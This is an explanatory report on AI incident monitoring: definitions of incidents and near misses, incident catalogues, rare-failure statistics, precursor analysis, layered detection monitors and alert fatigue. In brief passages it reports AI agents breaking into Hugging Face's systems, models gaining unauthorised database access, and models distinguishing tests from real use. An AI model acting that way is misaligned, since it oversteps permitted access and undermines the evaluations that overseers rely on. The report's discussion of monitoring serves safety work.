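# Incident monitoring, reporting and feedback in AI risk management

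## What counts as an AI incident, and how the feedback loop is meant to work

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system causes harm or contributes to it. Examples in the AI Incident Database, a US non-profit's public catalogue, include a self-driving car killing a pedestrian and a face recognition system leading police to arrest an innocent person. Monitoring means noticing such events, and reporting means telling the people who can act on them. The feedback loop is complete when those people use what they learn to change the system, its safeguards or the estimate of its risk.

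Companies test AI systems before release, but the tests miss some problems. A system may behave differently under conditions nobody tested, so people learn much about its behaviour only once it is in use and able to hurt someone (Frase and Dixon, *AI Incident Collection*). *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists attacks and unforeseen uses among the things that pre-release assessments cannot anticipate.

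Aviation and medicine had reporting systems decades before anyone catalogued AI failures. The AI Incident Database uses air travel as its model. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, which it attributes to decades of improvement in safety systems and training, driven by continual self-examination. The figure does not isolate the effect of reporting.

McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, traces the AI Incident Database to a 2018 spreadsheet and explains why it uses the word "incident". "Accident" and "malfunction" would have excluded intentional harm, "vulnerability" and "hazard" do not name events, and "crash" and "recall" were too specific. The database opened to the public in 2020. A second catalogue, the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC), began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks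 of AI, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, formed an expert group on AI incidents in January 2023 and launched a monitor of news reports the same year. Perset and Aranda (2024) set out the definitions that came from that work in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*.

### Where incidents enter risk management

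An organisation that manages risk identifies what could go wrong and estimates how likely and how severe it would be. It then treats the risk, for instance by fixing the system or restricting its use, monitors what happens, and revises its earlier judgements. Two documents set out the usual version of this cycle for AI.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance. The framework divides the work into four functions. "Map" covers identifying what the system is for, who will use it and whom it could hurt. "Measure" covers testing and tracking risks over time. "Manage" covers choosing how to treat risks and much of the work after release, including monitoring, incident response and telling affected people about errors. "Govern" applies across the other three and covers who is responsible for what.

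ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, follows the plan-do-check-act pattern of older quality management standards. Auditors can certify a company against it. The company assesses its risks and plans treatments, runs its systems under those plans, measures and audits the results, and makes improvements. When it finds that it has not met a requirement, it must deal with the consequences, look for the cause, decide whether to remove that cause, and review whether the remedy worked.

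In both documents, incidents enter the risk management process mainly through monitoring, but the lessons from them bear on every earlier step. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists several uses for incident reports: finding new risks, judging whether safeguards work, preventing repeats and pricing insurance. The first belongs to identification, the second to treatment and the last to estimation.

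Neither document explains in detail how to handle an AI incident. When NIST held a workshop on the subject in May 2026, the agenda still included definitions, life cycles and gaps in existing risk management guidance.

### The six steps of the loop

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website, and a parent asks it how much of a liquid medicine to give a small child. The chatbot misplaces the decimal point when converting milligrams to millilitres and recommends ten times the correct dose. The child falls ill. The pharmacy chain is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, and the company that built the chatbot is the developer. If the feedback loop works, six things follow.

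| Step | Who acts | What passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The parent, a pharmacist, or software that monitors the chatbot | Word that the dose was wrong, with the conversation and the time |
| Report | The pharmacy chain, to the developer and, where the law requires it, to an authority | An account of the event, with the saved log and the version of the system |
| Record | The developer's safety team, a regulator or a public database | An entry in a fixed format, which others can compare with similar cases |
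| Analyse | The developer's engineers with pharmacy staff, sometimes outside investigators | The cause (the faulty conversion) and the reason no safeguard caught it |
| Correct | Whoever controls the faulty part | A changed system, for example one that hands the arithmetic to a calculator |
| Check | Preferably someone other than the person who made the change | Evidence on whether the error has stopped, and a new estimate of the risk |

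The pharmacist sees the sick child and the developer can inspect the model, but neither can do both. Sidhu and colleagues say more generally that signs of an incident may be scattered across partner companies, cloud providers and application makers, none of which has the full view. What the first people in the chain save therefore limits what analysts can find out later. Analysts need technical records, such as what the user typed and what the system was allowed to do, and organisational records, such as who approved a change and which safeguards the company had documented.

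"Reporting" can mean either formal notice or a broader exchange of information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) reserves the word for formal notice to a government authority, and uses "information sharing" for the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. The feedback loop needs both, because notifying a regulator does not fix the fault unless somebody also tells the engineers.

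International guidance covers how to record an incident in more detail than what to do afterwards. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out 29 criteria for describing an incident, seven of them mandatory, but state that the framework gives no specific guidelines on preventive or corrective action. A company could complete all 29 fields about the overdose without changing the chatbot. Frase and Dixon warned that collecting incident data does not automatically improve safety.

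### Flaw, hazard, near miss, incident

A tester who finds the faulty conversion in the laboratory has found a *flaw*, a defect that people can report before it leads to any incident. Once the pharmacy offers the chatbot to parents, there is a *hazard*, a condition or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. If a parent has filled the syringe but a pharmacist on the phone tells them to stop, that is a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not. If the child swallows the medicine and falls ill, that is an *incident*.

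Definitions of hazards and incidents vary. Wei and Heim call the defective condition of a system the hazard and its exposure to the outside world a "situation". They count both near misses and harmful events as incidents, whereas Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards. The same phone call from the pharmacist is therefore an incident under Wei and Heim's scheme and a hazard under Perset and Aranda's.

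A scheme that counts near misses has to define how close to harm an event must come. The AI Incident Database has a fairly strict rule, set out in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), that something independent of the system must have prevented the harm. The pharmacist meets this test. If a dose checker inside the chatbot blocks the answer, the event usually doesn't count, because a safeguard worked as designed and contained the error. A wrong answer that nobody relies on usually doesn't count either. Such cases may still go into the database as "issues", its term for alleged harm that has not yet occurred or been detected.

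The rule keeps the catalogue from filling up with ordinary product errors. It also means that a company whose dose checker blocks a thousand answers a day may have no incident to record, even though the blocked answers are strong evidence of a flaw.

### What the three catalogues count

The AI Incident Database covers events in which an AI system played a part in alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. Its editors apply a but-for test, asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. They do not rule on whether each allegation is true.

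The OECD counts an event as an AI incident only if harm has occurred. Perset and Aranda list four kinds of harm: injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal protections, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The AI system may lead to the harm directly or indirectly. If harm is only plausible, the event is a hazard.

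Under the definition quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, AIAAIC counts an event as an incident only if it is sudden and comes to public notice. The event must also amount to a "disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis" and cause harm or have the potential to. The repository also collects controversies. According to its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, AIAAIC is particularly interested in cases where a system's real or perceived opacity contributed to a backlash, which fits the repository's beginnings in the study of reputational risk.

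The same failed fraud can be classified differently under different definitions of an AI incident. In an example from Atherton and McGregor, a criminal uses a cloned voice to persuade a bank customer to send money, but a bank employee steps in before the transfer. They treat this as near harm, so the AI Incident Database would count it as an incident if it were adequately documented. Under the OECD's definition it is a hazard, unless the customer's distress amounts to psychological harm, which the definition also covers. AIAAIC's wording could admit it as an incident once the story became public, since potential harm is enough.

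The databases divide differently over a public warning. In September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for urgent action to regulate advanced AI. The OECD's monitor has an entry for the warning, with the general public as the affected party. The AI Incident Database's rules require a specific event, not just a general risk or criticism. The warning probably doesn't meet AIAAIC's definition of an incident either, since a call for regulation is not itself a disruption or a loss.

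The totals depend partly on how each database defines an incident. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives 1,460 incidents for the AI Incident Database, against 9,218 incidents and a further 5,312 hazards for the OECD's monitor, and cautions researchers to check how each was built before using its counts. The databases also collect incidents differently. The OECD uses software to crawl the news, while human editors review submissions to the AI Incident Database. The two totals alone cannot show whether harm from AI is common or rare.

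A shared standard is being drafted, but it may not bring agreement on whether near misses count as incidents. Garris's *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* describes a working draft that would turn the OECD's reporting framework into an international standard, at the OECD's request, with a target date of October 2027. Unlike the OECD's definition, the draft's covers events that *can* result in harm, including near misses. *AI Incident Management*, by Raunak and Cihon (2026) at NIST, proposes one working definition for attacks on AI systems and another for misuse and malfunction. An attack counts if it puts the system's security in imminent jeopardy, whereas a malfunction counts only if it caused harm. Under these definitions, an attempt to tamper with the chatbot's dosing data could be an incident before anyone fell ill, but the misplaced decimal point could not. AI laws use still narrower terms and set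 their own thresholds for what a company must report.

### One failure, many users

A single software flaw can cause the same error many times, so the number of incidents depends on what is counted. Suppose the chatbot gives the same wrong dose to 400 parents over a weekend. Thirty of them measure it out, other people stop 27 of those in time, and three children fall ill. The flaw has caused three harmful events, or 30 events if near misses are included. The whole weekend could also be a single incident, since the OECD's definition allows an incident to be a "series of events".

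Sidhu and colleagues list how to count AI incidents among the field's open problems. Nobody has settled when an incident begins and ends, whether repeats of a failure count separately, or how to count harm that one model causes across many people and deployments.

Under the AI Incident Database's working rules, an event is a "variant" of a known incident if it involves the same system, substantially similar causes and substantially similar harms. Editors may open a new record when merging the events would hide differences in the actors, places or official responses. For a coordinated campaign, such as a run of fake videos, Atherton and McGregor allow one record for the whole and further records for parts that matter in their own right, but advise against a new record for every post or target. These rules are sensible for looking up incidents but less suitable for measuring their rate, because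 the count depends partly on which events an editor thought worth listing separately.

How events are grouped into incidents can also change how severe they appear. Perset and Aranda note that smaller incidents may accumulate into a serious one, and they chose the phrase "series of events" to allow for this. If a pharmacy's chatbot caused three children to be poisoned over one weekend, three separate records of a brief illness might each look minor, but a single record covering all three would not.

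The engineer can repair the conversion using a single record. Checking whether the repair reduced the danger requires the number of children harmed before and after it, as well as the number of parents who asked. The pharmacy chain can get the number of parents from its logs, but a newspaper story about three sick children probably will not include it.

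## Why risk estimates need data from real use

The company behind the pharmacy chatbot can put 10,000 dosing questions to it before release and check every answer. Suppose the chatbot gets all of them right. To turn this result into an estimate of risk, the company needs three quantities: how often the chatbot recommends a wrong dose in real use (the frequency), how much harm a wrong dose does (the severity), and what share of wrong doses a safeguard stops before a child swallows the medicine. They combine with the number of uses:

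expected harm = uses × failures per use × share of failures that safeguards miss × harm per missed failure

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot that answers 100 million questions a year and gives one wrong dose per 100,000 answers would recommend 1,000 wrong doses a year. If pharmacists, parents and the built-in dose checker together stop 90% of them, 100 reach a child. If they stop only half, 500 do, even though the chatbot's error rate is the same. Laboratory tests can provide only part of the information needed to estimate each of the number of questions, the error rate and the share of wrong doses stopped.

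| Quantity | What tests before release can supply | What only real use can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | The error rate on questions the testers thought of | How often real users ask the questions that trip the system |
| Severity | What ten times the dose of a given medicine does to a child | How many parents act on the answer, and how ill the children become |
| Safeguards | Whether the dose checker stops the errors that testers feed it | Whether people and software together stop the errors that actually occur |

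The gaps in the right-hand column exist for AI in general. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with contributions from over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find a lack of evidence on how to measure the severity and prevalence of emerging risks, and on how far safeguards reduce them in practice. They also describe an experiment in which language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so even the frequency that testers measure may not hold outside the test.

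### What 10,000 clean tests allow

A chatbot that passes every test question may still have a failure rate above zero. If it fails with probability p on each question, independently of the others, the chance of n right answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5%. At any higher failure rate, a run with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

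For 10,000 tests, the bound is 3 in 10,000, or up to 30,000 failures over 100 million uses. The real number may be far lower, but the tests cannot rule out 30,000. To lower the bound to one failure in 100 million uses, the company would need 300 million tests without a failure, three times the number of questions its customers ask in a year.

Medicine has long had the same problem. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addressed the rule to surgeons who claimed no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of operations. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging that 167 patients had received without a serious reaction. The rule gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the rate of such reactions. The older agent's rate was 0.15%,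 so the 167 cases could not rule out that the new agent caused serious reactions twelve times as often.

People go wrong when they use the upper bound on a rate as a forecast. The newborn daughter of one of Winkler's co-authors was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the upper bound of 3/13,000 as the false alarm rate looked cautious, but it put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%, about a third of the 5.3% given by the paper's best estimate of that rate.

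The rule of three treats each test as a pass or fail. Developers can learn more from the same tests by estimating how likely each request is to produce a failure, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) showed in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A model may refuse a request for instructions to make chlorine gas during the test and still comply once in a thousand tries. The researchers estimated this probability for every request in a test set, took the ten highest values, fitted a line to how the top values rise as the number of requests grows, and extended the line. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the failure probability of the most dangerous request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and was too low 34% of the time.

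This improves on counting passes, and developers can use it to spot risks before anyone has been hurt. But it relies on the strong assumption that the test requests resemble the ones users will send. Jones and colleagues note that data from a trial release can partly correct a mismatch, but not one that develops later. Their forecasts span at most three orders of magnitude, whereas going from a thousand test questions to the billions that deployed models handle daily spans at least six. The method also forecasts only what a model will write, not how many people will be harmed as a result.

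### Updating a failure rate

Once the chatbot is in use, the company can use Bayes' rule to update its estimate with each month's failure count. The company starts with a prior, a distribution that expresses what it believed about the failure rate before the new data, and weights each possible rate by how well it explains the new count. The figures in the following example are invented.

Let λ be the number of incidents per million conversations. The company's prior for λ is a gamma distribution, which describes positive quantities and has two parameters, a and b. Its mean is a/b, and it carries about as much weight as data from b million conversations with an incident count of a. From its tests and the record of an earlier version, the company chooses a = 2 and b = 4, which gives a mean of 0.5 incidents per million conversations and a 95% range from 0.06 to 1.4.

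The first 6 million conversations then bring nine incidents. If incidents occur independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of k incidents in N million conversations is proportional to λ^k e^(−Nλ). The prior is proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ). Multiplying the two gives

λ^(a+k−1) e^(−(b+N)λ)

which is another gamma distribution, with parameters a + k and b + N. The whole update is two additions: 2 + 9 = 11 and 4 + 6 = 10. The new mean is 1.1 incidents per million, with a range from 0.55 to 1.8. Over 100 million conversations, the company should now expect 110 incidents where it had expected 50.

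The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) teaches the method with real plant data. Its example is the loss of offsite power, when a reactor loses its electricity supply from the grid. The prior comes from an industry-wide study and has a = 1.58 and b = 43.96 reactor-years, which gives a mean of about 0.036 events a year. The plant had one event in 9.2 years, which would by itself suggest a rate of 0.11. Adding the numbers as above gives 0.049, which is closer to the prior because the industry's longer record has more weight than the plant's single event.

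When data are scarce, a risk estimate depends heavily on the choice of prior. For the 167 patients without a reaction, Winkler and colleagues compared several priors that statisticians regard as neutral and got upper bounds on the reaction rate from almost zero to 1.8%. A prior based on the older agent's known reaction rate gave 0.11%. They conclude that analysts should use what they know and say so, instead of picking a prior because it looks objective. For an AI system, much of that knowledge would have to come from the incident record of its predecessors, so a developer that never collected one has to guess the prior for the next model too.

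### When nobody reports anything

If the first 6 million conversations had produced no reports, the same calculation would have lowered the estimate from 0.5 to 0.2 incidents per million. That reduction is justified only if people report the incidents that happen. If they report only a share r of them, N million conversations count as only rN million. At a reporting rate of 1%, the 6 million conversations count as only 60,000, and the estimate barely falls, from 0.5 to 0.49.

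The rule of three changes in the same way, from 3/n to 3/(rn). With no reports in a million uses, the upper bound is 3 incidents per million if every incident leads to a report, but 300 per million if only 1% do (r = 0.01).

*Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where 99% of residents report that they had no burglaries. That city is probably safe, but if only 10% of residents report this and the others don't answer, we can infer much less about the others. Similarly, when a drug trial found no adverse effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied and for how long.

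Few industries know what share of their incidents get reported. US aviation has an estimate for one kind of event, collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Wei and Heim cite a study that estimated 91% of these were reported, in a system where one main channel and at least ten others feed the same regulator. Nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for chatbots, and there are reasons to expect a low one. For example, a parent whose child is sick after taking a medicine may blame the illness or their own measuring and never think of the chatbot.

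The rate of reported incidents can also change while the danger stays the same. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) describes detection bias in drug research, where doctors who watch one group of patients more closely find more adverse events in it, whether or not the drug caused them. Reported incidents may likewise rise when a company starts monitoring its chatbot properly and fall when it dismisses its monitoring staff. To interpret a trend, analysts must also separate growth in use from growth in harm.

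### Safety as a problem of control

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes a case for feedback that doesn't rely on statistics. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that accidents in complex systems often happen even though no part has broken. She treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person, software or an organisation, acts on a process and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses its actions using a model of the process's current state and how the process will respond. When that model no longer matches the process, an action that would be right if the model were accurate can be dangerous.

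Leveson gives the example of NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which was lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the landing legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded, and the software registered it as contact with the ground. The software then shut down the engines, which would have been correct if the craft had landed, but it was still in the air.

Leveson applies the same scheme to organisations. Engineers control the technical system, managers control the engineers' work, and regulators set limits for the managers. At every level, instructions pass down and information has to come back up. At launch, the pharmacy company's model of its chatbot is the test report. Then the developer updates the language model, parents start asking about a medicine that was not on sale during the tests, and the company cuts the number of pharmacists who answer the phone. Each change makes the report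 less accurate. If no information comes back, managers go on making decisions based on the outdated report.

The rule of three and the Poisson count both assume a steady failure rate, but real systems change, and Leveson holds that they tend to become riskier under pressure to save money. A test result therefore becomes less informative over time. Leveson's account also implies that a single report can be very valuable. One parent's report of the misplaced decimal point is useless for estimating a rate, but it corrects the engineers' understanding of how the chatbot converts units. Bengio and colleagues list systems-theoretic process analysis, the hazard analysis method that Leveson developed from this theory, among the methods that researchers have applied to AI. It does not produce a probability, so it complements the estimates above but cannot replace them.

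### Disasters that leave no record

All of this assumes that failures are numerous and that society can recover from the early ones. Some of the feared AI disasters meet neither condition. If a model helped somebody release an engineered pathogen, the first incident could kill a great many people, and a feedback loop that started with it would start too late. The absence of such an event would not be reassuring either. A disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 90% chance of not happening in ten years. Without other evidence, ten years with no disaster give a 95% upper bound of about 26% on the annual chance of one.

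Nobody can estimate the frequency of an unprecedented catastrophe by counting past cases, and a regulator who required such a count before acting would have to wait for the disaster to happen. But major accidents usually require several things to go wrong at once, and some of these failures also happen separately, and much more often, without causing a disaster. Safety analysts call such events precursors.

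In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut off the emergency cooling water, but the reactor was running at low power and they found the mistake in time. In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators made the same mistake, and part of the reactor core melted. In 1978 a review committee had urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to analyse accident precursors as they occurred. The agency set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, according to the National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

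The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* starts from the event reports that nuclear plants must file. Analysts screen out the minor events and calculate how close the plant came to core damage in the rest. If something happened that could start an accident, such as a loss of offsite power, they take that event as given and calculate the probability that the remaining safety equipment would also have failed. If equipment was out of order but no such event occurred, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. A fault counts as a precursor if that increase is at least one in a million. For an event that could start an accident, the threshold is the same or higher, depending on the plant. The NRC calls a precursor "significant" if the result of the calculation is at least one in a thousand.

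*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) covers 165 reports that plants filed in one year. The first screening removed 141, and nine of the remaining 24 were precursors. One more precursor came from an inspection. The scores had little to do with how dramatic an event looked. At the Waterford plant in Louisiana, a transformer burned for 41 minutes and the reactor shut down. The analysts put the chance of core damage at 6 in a million, under the threshold for that plant. At FitzPatrick in New York, a failed gasket caused an oil leak that left an emergency generator impaired for 195 days. The NRC scored it between 1 and 10 in a million, the same range as the fire, but it counted as a precursor.

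Hunter's figures show that the NRC identified 74 precursors, or near misses, from 2015 to 2024, and that two of them, both losses of offsite power, account for about 65% of the total risk. A regulator who tracked only the number of precursors could therefore miss a large change in risk.

NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program and Operating Experience (OpE) Program* records that an internal review team recommended in March 2017 that the agency abolish the ASP programme and move its work to other programmes. The programme continued, and the agency released the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in June 2026.

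### How far precursors help with AI

The NRC can score a leaking gasket because it has a model of each plant that gives the combinations of failures that lead to core damage and the probability of each. AI developers have no equivalent model. Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Researchers have begun to adapt probabilistic risk assessment, the nuclear industry's method, to advanced AI, but they still have to estimate the probabilities for most steps by judgement. Reactors also change slowly enough for decades of experience to remain relevant, whereas a new AI model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked.

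How useful precursors are depends on the type of disaster. They should be most useful for cyberattacks by AI agents, since intrusions happen at every scale and investigators can often reconstruct the steps. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the harm was limited, but the intrusion exposed weaknesses that could matter in a worse one. For biological weapons, analysts can list the steps an attacker must take, and a developer can count the suspicious requests it blocks. But the developer can't see what people do with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run themselves. If a disaster would happen in a way nobody has imagined, its precursors may well occur, but nobody will know to look for them.

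Tracking precursors also depends on reporting. A year with no recorded precursors is good news only if people would have reported any that occurred, so the 1% problem applies to precursors too. Even so, a precursor programme avoids much of the objection. It lets people learn about a disaster from survivable and far more common events, and it can justify action before the disaster has ever happened. An empty list of precursors does not justify inaction, however, because the analysts may have been looking for the wrong ones.

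### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to make decisions about AI while these gaps remain, a situation Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may lock in rules that are ineffective or harmful, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious damage.

One way to ease the dilemma is to accept more kinds of evidence. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, requested by the state's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that policymakers should draw on modelling, simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other technologies as well as on observed harm. Little other evidence exists for a disaster without precedent. But such evidence depends on assumptions about how people and systems will behave, which data from real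 use would check. The report therefore also recommends a system for reporting adverse events.

The other way is to get the evidence sooner. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as an attempt to do this. The law requires companies to disclose how they manage risks and gives the state ways to check what they say. They write that in the year after the law passed, some hypothetical risks became documented ones, as models exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. In those cases waiting did produce evidence, and the harm turned out to be bearable. A legislator worried about engineered pathogens cannot count on the harm being bearable, and so has more reason to act on models and tests alone.

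## How developers and deployers detect incidents

When a pharmacy chatbot tells a parent to give ten times the right dose, the server still logs a successful response. The feedback loop starts only if somebody recognises that the answer is wrong and tells a person who can warn the parent or change the chatbot.

Sidhu and colleagues outline how developers of large models run automated checks at several speeds. Classifiers, models that sort text into categories, screen what users and the chatbot write during the conversation. These classifiers have to be fast, so slower models that can do more analysis then review the conversations they flag. Other software searches the accumulated logs from time to time. Developers rely on people to report incidents that these checks miss.

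| Layer | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time classifiers | Kinds of content the developer has anticipated, early enough to block them | New kinds of failure, and wrong answers that look normal |
| Slower review of flagged cases | Context and intent that a fast classifier cannot weigh | Whatever the first layer did not flag |
| Periodic analysis of logs | Patterns across many conversations or accounts | Single failures, and harm that needs a response within minutes |
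| User reports | Effects outside the conversation, such as a sick child | Harm that the user does not connect with the AI system |
| Outside researchers | Flaws, sometimes before they hurt anyone | How often a flaw causes trouble in real use |
| The press and the courts | Severe or unusual cases, including some a company kept to itself | Common minor harms, and most technical detail |

Software finds known material more easily than new material. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes counts of its reports of child sexual abuse material by detection method. In the first half of 2026, 12,614 reports came from hash matching and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new images. Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. It can't detect errors such as wrong medication doses, because nobody has a list of fingerprints for them.

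Such totals are hard to compare between companies. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 child-safety reports for the same six months, over eight times Anthropic's total. The gap could come from more users, different products or better detection.

Channels for outside reports also vary. Sidhu and colleagues read the public safety frameworks of 11 developers and found that six explicitly described a reporting channel and eight described a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find flaws. The companies may do things their frameworks leave out. Anthropic gives users an email address for safety problems, and Microsoft's portal for researchers accepts anonymous reports. These channels suit people who know they have found a flaw and which company is responsible for it. A parent with a sick child is more likely to call the pharmacy or a doctor, so the developer learns about the dose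 only if the pharmacy or doctor reports it.

### What people notice and monitors miss

Microsoft's records show how much detection still depended on people in the first years of commercial language models. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used the company's internal incident database, which counts any fault in a service as an incident, whether or not it harmed anyone. They collected hundreds of thousands of closed incidents from June 2020 to February 2024, selecting those that belonged to a generative AI service or had words such as "GPT" in the title. For comparison, they drew an equal number from Microsoft's other cloud services.

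People, mostly engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the incidents in AI services, and automated monitors reported the rest. In the other services, people reported only 13.7%. False alarms made up 11.0% of the monitors' reports in AI services, compared with 3.8% in the other services.

Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the immaturity of the AI services, 45.9% of which were still in development or preview. Engineers had also adapted many monitors from older services. The monitors were less varied too, with about 26 different ones for every 100 incidents that monitors reported, compared with 74 for other services. One monitor in the study opens an incident when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. A response giving the wrong dose would not trigger it, because the call succeeds. In 14.5% of a hand-labelled sample of severe incidents, the model returned poor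 or inappropriate content without a technical error. The researchers note that users often found these incidents.

Reports from people took longer to deal with than reports from automated monitors. Monitors' reports name the failing service and often link to a repair guide, and 90.7% of them reached the right team at the first attempt. Engineers had to reassign 14.3% of the AI incidents that people reported. Overall, AI incidents took 1.7 times as long to bring under control as incidents in other services.

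The data come from one company and stop in early 2024, so today's monitors may do better. Most of the severe incidents were slow services and failed deployments, which are easier to detect automatically than harmful advice. The 38.3% is also a share of *recorded* incidents. Failures that neither a monitor nor a person noticed are not in the database, so the study does not measure what proportion of all failures each catches.

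### From a flag to a decision

Detecting a danger does not ensure that anyone acts on it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles ChatGPT users who may be planning violence. Automated systems flag the account, and trained reviewers read the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the case, ban the account or escalate the case for deeper investigation. The company tells the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Users can appeal against a ban.

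OpenAI published this description 11 weeks after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. According to the authorities, the suspect killed eight people and then herself. OpenAI's systems had flagged her account in June 2025. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, but management decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI closed the account, but she opened a second one, which the company says it discovered only after the shooting.

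Who decided not to alert the police is in dispute. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes 30 complaints filed in September by people who were at the school. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the police and that the public relations team overruled them. OpenAI denies that public relations played any part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

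Under either version, the software found the account and the reviewers took it seriously, but nobody told the police, who could have visited the user. The ban also made the user harder to monitor, because the conversations continued on an account OpenAI did not know about. Nobody can know whether a call to the police would have prevented the attack. OpenAI now says its criteria for contacting the police allow for users who never state a target, a method and a time. With looser criteria, OpenAI will report more dangerous people, but also more people who would never have hurt anyone.

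### Why most alerts are false

Reviewers must make such judgements quickly, because the events they are looking for are rare and the alerts are not. Suppose a share p of conversations contain the failure, and the monitor flags a share h of those (its hit rate) and a share f of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). Then

share of alerts that are real = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

In the pharmacy chatbot example, one answer in 100,000 gives a wrong dose. If a monitor has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, it flags nine of the ten wrong doses in a million answers. It also flags 1% of the 999,990 correct answers, which is about 10,000. Nine of the 10,009 alerts are therefore real, or fewer than one in a thousand.

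At 100 million questions a year, this monitor produces about 2,700 alerts a day. If each takes three minutes to check, the company needs 17 people reading alerts for eight hours a day, and together they will find two or three wrong doses daily. After hundreds of false alarms, reviewers start to skim alerts and dismiss them, which is known as alert fatigue. If they overlook half the real cases the monitor flags, the hit rate of the whole process drops to 45%, even though the monitor's own hit rate is still 90%.

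Raising the hit rate to 100% would barely help, since the reviewers would then find ten real cases among 10,010 alerts. Lowering the false-alarm rate matters far more. A second, slower check with the same two rates would pass on eight of the nine real cases and about 100 of the false ones, so about one alert in 13 would be real. The reviewers would have about 30 alerts a day and could read each one properly, but one more wrong dose per million answers would be missed. These figures assume that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. A second model that misjudges the same phrasing as the first would remove fewer false alarms.

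Microsoft's monitors did much better, with only 11% false alarms, because they track a different kind of event, such as a high failure rate across a whole service. A rule for that seldom fires, and when it does, something is usually wrong. A monitor for the wrong dose has to pick out one bad answer among 100,000 good ones.

A company may not know its monitor's hit rate. Measuring it requires finding the cases the monitor missed, which in this example occur once in every million answers. A reviewer who read 10,000 unflagged conversations at random would almost certainly find none. The company can plant wrong doses in the logs and count how many the monitor flags, but that only tests for errors someone has thought of.

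### What an investigator needs, and what it costs in privacy

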